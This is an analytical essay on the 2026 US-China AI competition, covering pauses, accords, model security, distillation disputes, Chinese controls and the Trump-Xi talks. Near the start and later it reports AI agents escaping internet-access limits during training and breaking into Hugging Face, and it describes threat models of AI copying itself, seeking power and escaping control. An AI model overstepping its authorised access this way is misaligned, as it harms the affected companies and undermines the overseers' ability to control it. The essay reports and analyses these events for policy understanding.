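In late September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. The company then announced a much broader pause, covering training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

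Neither company waited for a Chinese promise to pause before pausing its own work, which contradicts the claim that no American laboratory would stop while Chinese ones kept working. But most of the pauses were short. If OpenAI was six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, a two-week pause reduced its lead by one thirteenth. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop, because customers don't want agents that attack other companies' computers.

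Some OpenAI staff wanted to go further. Leo Gao, who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared a safety standard.

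### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Two weeks earlier, Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax. He could sign the accord and still reject a slowdown, because a company with auditors and a board committee can train its models as fast as before. The signature is therefore better evidence that the government accepted some oversight than that it had given up on winning the race.

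### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's September essay is the most prominent attempt by an American executive to combine restraint with competition. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack convinced him that more capable agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, through a network of hijacked computers.

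His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The companies would need government support, because competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

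Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they have room to slow down. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he warns that Chinese projects would take risks with alignment that American companies are avoiding. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he writes, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

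The New Indian Express objects that the essay calls for the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. The two aims are compatible only if China slows down more. If American laboratories start 12 months ahead and work at three quarters of their normal pace for two years, they make 18 months of progress. If Chinese laboratories make 24 months of progress in that time, the American lead shrinks to six months. The lead stays at 12 months if chip controls hold China to 18 months of progress, and it grows only if the controls slow China further.

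Amodei's plan therefore depends heavily on chip controls, which the government was loosening for the H200. It also depends on how China responds to them. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before their advantage became permanent.

The New Indian Express points out that in the game-theory model by Roussel and colleagues, the follower stops racing when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its supply of chips falls. By the newspaper's count, Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information with Beijing about AI incidents, although such information might do more to make China cautious.

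An international speed limit on self-improvement would also be hard to enforce. Amodei's model for it is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that limited nuclear missiles, but self-improvement can't be measured by satellite as missile launchers could be counted.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. The passage about Chinese projects partly addresses this objection, because Amodei names alignment failure as a danger there too. Bauschard's other objection is harder to answer, because a country can lead in models while its rival leads in robots and factories. "The lead" therefore needs a clearer definition before anyone can decide how much of it to give up for safety.

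Other critics think Amodei would slow the United States too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic from smaller companies that couldn't afford to comply. Karpf notes that Anthropic had just made a profit two quarters in a row. A leading company could gain from rules that kept rivals from catching up, but the same rules would delay its own products.

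At the end of November 2026 Amodei proposed principles for American legislation, including risk assessments, independent audits and speed limits on self-improvement. But he rejected a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that careful development will turn out well without really arguing for it.

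Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he therefore wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries to then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. He and Amodei would both let China's pace limit how cautious the United States is, but Lifland would pause first to test whether China would slow down too.

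## Theft, copying and closure since 2024

Amodei's plan for a slowdown depends on preventing China from getting American models. If the United States and China were already racing to automate research, we would expect more theft and more secrecy, even where secrecy cost companies money. Some of this has happened since 2024, but Chinese companies have also given away models that are nearly as good as the best American ones.

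### How well companies protect their models

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system could be expected to stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for the report.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
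| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a company's other secrets. Many employees use a model, but few need a copy of its weights. The model's design takes up much less space, more people have to know it, and an engineer can leave with it memorized. A RAND report of July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, proposes five similar security levels for research methods. A brief conversation can give away some of these methods, as Aschenbrenner also warned.

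*Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that companies' levels on this scale aren't publicly stated anywhere. Anthropic came close to stating its level in May 2025, when it adopted a standard meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not state programmes that target the company specifically. That is roughly level three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, working from outside the industry, estimated that it was at level two or three.

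Level five remains a goal. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, members of the RAND team propose a national sprint to reach it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns level five into detailed requirements, was still in its first revision in 2026. If either government made stealing a particular model a top priority, the company that owned it probably couldn't stop the theft.

### Thefts and intrusions

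In the clearest proven case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors charged him with theft in March 2024 and added the espionage counts a year later.

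Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, so the verdict doesn't show that Beijing ordered the theft. Linwei Ding copied the files in 2022 and 2023, when AI did very little AI research, so the prospect of an intelligence explosion is unlikely to have motivated him.

Some alleged thefts have nothing to do with China. In August 2025 xAI filed a civil suit accusing a former engineer of copying confidential material before he was due to start work at OpenAI. The case shows that an American laboratory would have reasons to restrict what its staff can see even if no foreign government were interested.

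Public evidence of state intrusions into AI companies is limited. OpenAI said in October 2024 that a group it suspected of being based in China had tried and failed to hack its employees through malicious emails. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and read discussions of its technology, but the company believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

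There appears to be no publicly known case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, or arguably two. A Meta model leaked in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024, both apparently through people who had been given access.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no state has succeeded. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such intruders usually go undiscovered for years. If discovery took three years, a theft in early 2026 would come to light in 2029. If AI progress were ten times faster than normal, those three years would bring as much progress as thirty ordinary years.

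Chinese models still lag behind American ones, which is also some evidence against a successful theft, since a company with stolen American weights could catch up almost immediately. But a government might keep a stolen model for secret research and never let a company release it.

### Accusations of distillation

American companies complain far more about distillation than about break-ins. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reports that DeepSeek had not publicly answered a similar accusation that OpenAI made earlier that month.

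US officials took up the complaint over the summer, accusing Moonshot of stealing intellectual property for its Kimi K3 model. Researchers objected that there was no evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Several US agencies then issued a joint warning about "industrial-scale" distillation. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

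China's government rejects the charge, and in July it accused American companies of training their models on Chinese ones (AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026)). In September its Commerce Ministry called the American warning groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times).

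Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to distil Claude, which isn't available in China at all. American developers are in an awkward position to complain, because they have been widely accused of training on others' work without permission, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out. The accusations against the Chinese companies remain unproven, and outsiders can't check the number of exchanges without Anthropic's records.

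Even if all true, the accusations don't show that Beijing organised the copying. A company that wants to catch up cheaply has a commercial reason to distil a better model. Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the episode, because its argument that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips supports the export controls it has long wanted.

American companies have since made copying harder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and American models now reveal less of their reasoning. If Chinese progress has depended heavily on distillation, these measures should slow it. The article estimates that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. But the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, so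 a longer lag wouldn't show which measure had caused it. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

One comparison instead suggests that Moonshot's models moved closer to closed ones. For each open-weight model, the engineer Sebastian Raschka measured how many days before its release a closed model had reached the same score. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro (HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*). But K3.1 Pro came out in early November, so Moonshot may have done much of the training before the new defences took effect.

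People in Washington openly cite rivalry with China as a reason for these measures. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that several people told her during a visit that stopping distillation and tightening export controls would put the United States far enough ahead to slow down comfortably, but none of them could say how far ahead that was.

### Closure in the United States

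Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best-known model that an American company has withheld from the public. Anthropic withheld it because it can find weaknesses in software without human help. In November 2026 it was still available only to selected organisations, for defensive security work.

In June the government went further and barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Anthropic couldn't immediately verify where its users were, so the order temporarily shut the models down worldwide. The government relaxed the rule for Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but kept Mythos restricted to trusted American organisations.

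Fear of misuse explains why the government accepted Fable once it had better safeguards, but it doesn't fully explain a rule based on nationality. An American criminal could also misuse Mythos, while a hospital in an allied country would want it for defence. A government worried only about misuse would have checked what users meant to do with the model. The government also seems to have wanted to reserve the capability for Americans, although its rule shut out allies as well as China.

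These restrictions also worried officials in Beijing. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese officials feared the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese systems. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called for China to build its own equivalent. In the same weeks, China's Commerce Ministry was discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models. This is one of the few times one country's secrecy has visibly alarmed the other, as the security dilemma predicts, though Chinese officials also had other reasons for wanting limits.

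The other signs of American closure are more commercial. OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers to protect its competitive position. Both companies had strong American rivals, and OpenAI's decision came almost two years before DeepSeek's R1 alarmed US policymakers.

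There is little evidence that laboratories now wait longer before releasing their models. The oldest of the three unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic had been inside the company for a few months. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its training in August 2022. Showing a trend would require the dates on which many models finished training, which companies rarely publish.

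Companies have also become more careful about their staff. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting because of concern about Chinese espionage. A year later it reported that OpenAI had limited how many employees could see its most sensitive work. The companies' stated fear was foreign spying, but limiting access also makes it harder for an engineer to take a method to an American competitor.

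Anthropic has also tried to identify Chinese users. In March 2026 it added code to its programming tool, Claude Code, that detected whether a user was in China or connected with a Chinese AI laboratory. A developer found the code, and Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool starting 10 July. Anthropic said it had added the code to combat distillation and would remove it, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*.

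### Chinese limits on researchers and exports

China has gone further than the United States in restricting people's travel. For years its government has controlled foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. In 2025 officials advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before any foreign trip (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*).

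The government tightened these limits twice in September. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) reports that new rules allowed the government to stop citizens from leaving if it considered them a potential threat to technology security. Officials then told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the purpose was to stop important knowledge from reaching the United States.

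These measures are the strongest signs from either side of a national contest, because the Chinese government imposed them even though they hurt its own companies. Engineers with international ambitions may now avoid leading Chinese laboratories, or emigrate before they become important enough to need permission. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could still cite researchers' movement between countries as evidence that there was no race to AGI.

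However, the limits don't show that Beijing expects an intelligence explosion. Much of the official anxiety followed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that started in China and moved to Singapore. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal and reportedly barred two Manus founders from leaving China during its investigation. A government that only wanted to keep valuable companies and engineers at home might have done the same.

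China has also begun to control exports of the models themselves. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also considered making theft or leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry published a draft list of controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI.

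Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a large model that met any of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains them:

- Training used at least 10²⁶ calculations. The largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters, or individual weights. Only four Chinese models had reached this size.
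- The model ranks among the world's ten best on any of several measures, such as overall performance, usage or safety.

The exemptions would still let foreign customers send questions to a covered model over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports could get automatic licences (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). In mid-November the list was still a draft, although exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October.

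The ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Its draft would ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure or government networks, which fits that explanation. The exemption for online access suggests a commercial motive too, because it would let Chinese companies earn money abroad without handing over their weights, as American companies already do. But online access also gives providers some protection against misuse, since they can monitor customers and cut them off.

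### China's open-weight models

On 27 July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, along with a technical report and important parts of its training software. This is evidence against a secret race, because a government in one would be unlikely to let its companies publish their best models. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also reports, citing Hugging Face, that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year.

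President Xi Jinping had endorsed openness ten days earlier at a conference in Shanghai, but his next point called for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, therefore warns against treating one line about openness as settled policy. Webster thinks Beijing insists on both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

Moonshot had good commercial reasons to release K3's weights. Three days after launching the model, it ran out of computing capacity and had to stop accepting new subscribers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that releasing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own chips, so the model can spread much further than Moonshot's capacity would allow. Open release also wins the trust of foreign customers who might hesitate to send their data to a Chinese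 company.

A follower loses less by publishing its models than a leader would. American laboratories already have better models, so K3 helps their research little, but as a cheap alternative it may take away customers whose payments fund American progress. China could therefore be competing hard and still publish its weights. Publication is evidence against a secret race, because anyone can inspect the models and see roughly how far Chinese companies have got. But it doesn't show what China would do if it were ahead, and the companies usually keep their training data and much of their code private.

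This openness has started to shrink for the best models. In spring 2026 Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* judged that this was probably company strategy, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept theirs open. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest flagship in the autumn. The draft export rules had been published by then, but Alibaba may have just wanted to sell access to its best product.

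Other companies kept publishing models but removed dangerous abilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent cut offensive hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with K3.1 Pro. The companies had reason to worry about misuse, since the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Fear of misuse explains these cuts better than a wish to hide progress, because the companies still released models that anyone could test.

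On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was still K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had released after the draft export rules appeared. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, but is not doing so. Some companies may release models sooner to get ahead of the final rules, because weights that are already public will not need a licence. A stronger sign of closure would be Beijing refusing a licence to a company that wanted to publish a model with no unusual hacking ability. Fear of misuse would be a poor explanation for that refusal, and the government would be giving up foreign customers to keep the technology at home.

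## What China has done, and the US-China talks

Beijing's travel limits and draft export rules show that it wants to keep AI experts and technology in China, but they don't show why. It might be trying to build superintelligence before the United States does, or it might only want Chinese factories, hospitals and armed forces to have good AI without depending on American suppliers.

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian thinks people who ask whether China takes AGI seriously should first decide what they mean by AGI and whom in China they are asking about. The term has become a buzzword in Chinese business, and a Shanghai bar called the "AGI Bar" makes fun of the hype. Party leaders and the heads of AI companies have described their aims quite differently, so a statement from one group is weak evidence of the other's aims.

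### The case that China isn't racing

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's strategy of putting long-term development first with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He calls the AI race "The Most Dangerous Fiction" in the title of another paper. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes that paper on the assumptions behind a race for lasting dominance, which include that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can eventually keep its advantage indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will reach that point some day, so he can take an intelligence explosion seriously and still deny that China is racing towards one.

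The Chinese government's main targets support his view, because they measure how widely people use AI, not how powerful it is. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus". It aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The plan does not directly mention AGI. When Xi addressed the Party's Politburo on AI in 2025, he called it a strategic technology but did not mention AGI either.

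RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025) describes similar priorities. Beijing wants AI to become a $100 billion industry and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries by 2030. RAND found that officials in Beijing talked about AI less abstractly than officials in Washington and focused on its economic and industrial uses. Chinese leaders also want AI to strengthen the armed forces, but they can get better drones and targeting systems without trying to build superintelligence.

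Some Party publications warn against expecting too much of AI. In an essay in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published by the magazine 红旗文稿 ("Red Flag Manuscripts"), Yang Jianlei describes AI as a tool of production. He denies that it is a mysterious "digital life" and thinks such beliefs could lead to strategic misjudgement. He sees an opportunity for China as developers turn from ever larger models to practical uses, because China has plentiful electricity and millions of manufacturers that can try AI out. The essay isn't a statement of policy, since the editors invited three experts, including Yang, and offered the experts' views for readers' reference.

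ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* sets out the disagreement as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer argues that China's leaders have backed AI with large funds for at least a decade, and that DeepSeek's success led to high-level meetings and new investment. The Skeptic doubts that the leaders are in a hurry to reach AGI. Xi had spoken of "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite, but had not ordered anything comparable for AGI. Much of the enthusiasm for DeepSeek went into adding its models to existing products, from the messaging service WeChat to air conditioners.

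But spreading AI through the economy doesn't rule out a race. Customers' payments can fund research, and factories can supply data for training better models. A secret AGI programme, like the Manhattan Project, would also be missing from public plans. But it would need many advanced chips, which China is short of, and it would have to take them from companies that would notice.

Translation causes another problem, because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious goal. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a Chinese policy text that encourages developers to "explore pathways" towards 通用人工智能. An official could cite that line to support research on either human-level AI or models that can do many different jobs. Qian's subtitle, "Without looking like it", suggests that China could pursue AGI without announcing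 a race.

### What Chinese laboratories say about self-improvement

Chinese companies talk much more openly than the Party does about automating AI research. At the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She said developers had begun to see a practical way to achieve it. Her audience included senior policymakers and investors, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026).

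Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), considers self-improvement a critical route to AGI and expects it to make AI harder for people to oversee. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI his company's primary objective.

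Leading Chinese companies, like their American competitors, are trying to get AI to improve AI, but they may not want or expect the same result. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. The writer jacquesthibs similarly has the impression that the companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

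This difference is only somewhat reassuring, because a company can start an intelligence explosion while trying only to improve its products. Such a company might also be less prepared than one that had spent years worrying about an intelligence explosion. But if its managers did not expect a decisive advantage, they would have less reason to hide their work or skip tests to finish first.

Executives also have reasons to exaggerate. Zhipu recently sold shares to the public, and the promise of a self-improving model can attract investors and government funding. Chinese researchers were more cautious at a conference in January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said a lack of the most advanced chipmaking machines still held China back. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said the United States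 had more computing power.

Yao thought China might also lack enough people willing to take very risky bets. Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable, and he was confident that they could usually reproduce a proven method within months. If he is right, Chinese laboratories are unlikely to start an intelligence explosion but could quickly try to join one. At a high multiplier, however, even a short delay would leave them far behind.

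### How much the state is helping

According to RAND, the Chinese state supports these companies through an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, state-backed laboratories in several cities, and a national network meant to pool computing power from public and private data centres. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Asia Society reports that its valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite its success.

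Part-ownership gives officials influence over DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that they have told the company to build superintelligence. RAND found that private companies drove most of China's AI growth and that the government allocated chips inefficiently. American export controls forced Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for further sanctions. A government in an all-out race would be more likely to put its best chips in one place, as China's leader does in *AI 2027*. The computing network could later make that easier if it works as planned.

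China's wish to make its own chips is equally ambiguous. In the Red Flag Manuscripts essay, Yang acknowledges that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, and calls for a path it can control itself. A government preparing for an intelligence explosion would want this, but so might any large economy after years of American export controls.

American intelligence agencies judged in their March 2025 annual threat assessment that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. A country could achieve this by selling its models and data centres around the world, so the judgement supports the view that China is competing hard but not that it is racing to superintelligence.

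China's leaders could still change their minds. Qian quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who was relieved in December 2025 that China's government didn't seem convinced of AGI's importance. He worried that if it became convinced later, catching up would be harder and very dangerous outcomes would be possible. This fits the commitment problem, because a government that suddenly discovered it was far behind would have little time for anything but drastic measures.

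### Chinese warnings about losing control

Chinese officials have warned for years that AI might escape human control. In September 2024 an official AI safety framework said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The 2025 version added that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence could come first, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website then linked loss of control to threats to human survival.

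In a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (translation from ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*). In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the host called it Xi's biggest speech on AI yet. A colleague thought Xi was partly addressing developing countries whose support China wants, which would give him a diplomatic reason to sound responsible.

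A week later Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, published a commentary on its website about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), 钟 (2026) cites both the physicist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of complete loss of control and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated. The commentary concludes that more and more people regard the risk as real, but that the answer is to govern AI faster while developing it, and "definitely not" to refuse to develop it.

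The commentary also criticises Washington for leaving AI development to the market and giving safety too little attention, and presents the Hugging Face attack as one result. A Chinese reader could conclude that uncontrolled AI is dangerous and that the danger comes mainly from American companies.

In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. His main worry was political control. He warned that hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society, and that AI could find weaknesses in critical systems. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called the article one of Beijing's clearest accounts of how it sees the dangers of AI. When Chinese officials call for "human control", some may be as concerned with who controls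 AI as with whether humans can control it at all.

In mid-November, the journal Qiushi published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

Readers disagree about how much this matters, partly over the wording. Some Chinese readers take Qiushi's term, 智能爆发, in the looser sense of a burst of intelligence. The usual Chinese translation of "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸, which uses the ordinary word for a bomb exploding. But the passage about human survival is alarming under either translation, and regulators had already described a sudden leap in intelligence the year before.

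It is unclear whether the passage signals a change in policy. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down. Qiushi's editors probably would not print such a warning if Party leaders objected, but leaders can allow a warning much more easily than they can act on it. The Party press had also discussed superintelligence in January, when the *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a dialogue between its commentator Peng Fei and the AI researcher Zeng Yi (彭 and 曾, 2026).

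None of these texts shows the leadership accepting a slowdown. Chen's article appeared the day after Amodei's essay on pacing AI but did not mention it. Chen warned that countries ahead in AI might use national security as a reason to restrict technology, monopolise standards and keep their systems closed. He was in effect accusing them of seeking dominance, although he didn't direct the accusation at proposals to slow down. A Chinese official could easily apply it to Amodei's proposal, because the proposal combines a slowdown with chip controls that would preserve the American lead.

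### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the May summit led to a joint Board of Trade. The clearest agreement on AI came in September, when the two governments promised to set up a channel to handle AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November.

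In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would set rules for AI and might have its headquarters in Shanghai. According to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. China would gain influence from hosting the organisation, so the proposal shows that it wants to shape the rules, but not necessarily that it would accept strict ones.

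The two sides described the 2026 meetings differently. The table takes American accounts from CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* and the post by jacquesthibs, and Xi's words from ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

| Meeting | What American leaders emphasised | What Chinese leaders emphasised |
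|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, the name "super intelligence", and no slowdown | Developing and managing AI for good, under human control |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and people staying involved in military decisions | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks, with AI always under human control |

In September Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more, mentioned that some people said two years, and said he didn't want to open American AI to China. His estimate is much longer than the roughly three months Kimi K3 took to match the score of closed models, though that comparison left out unreleased American models.

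Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue that a country with a long lead can afford to slow down. Trump drew the opposite conclusion, that a country so far ahead has no reason to share information or lose time. If he overestimates the lead, the United States may have less time to prepare for Chinese systems than he thinks.

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting are harder to reconcile. At a press conference the next day, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", which sounds like limits that both countries would accept, but in its statement China promised only more communication and coordination. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim about military decisions also became public that day. The White House had not published an account of the meeting by 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's short record of the meeting does little to clarify what the guardrails would cover.

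Bessent's claim covers more decisions than the 2024 agreement did, because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons. But staying "involved" is a weaker requirement than having control. An officer who had ten seconds to approve an AI's list of targets would be involved in the decision without being able to check it.

There appears to be no public record of the AI dialogue meeting. Officials held the first Board of Trade meeting by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it six days later. The lack of a similar announcement suggests that the AI dialogue has not yet begun, although the two governments could have met privately.

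Both governments evidently wanted better relations, and their leaders discussed cooperation, but Washington was still trying to stay ahead in computing power. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

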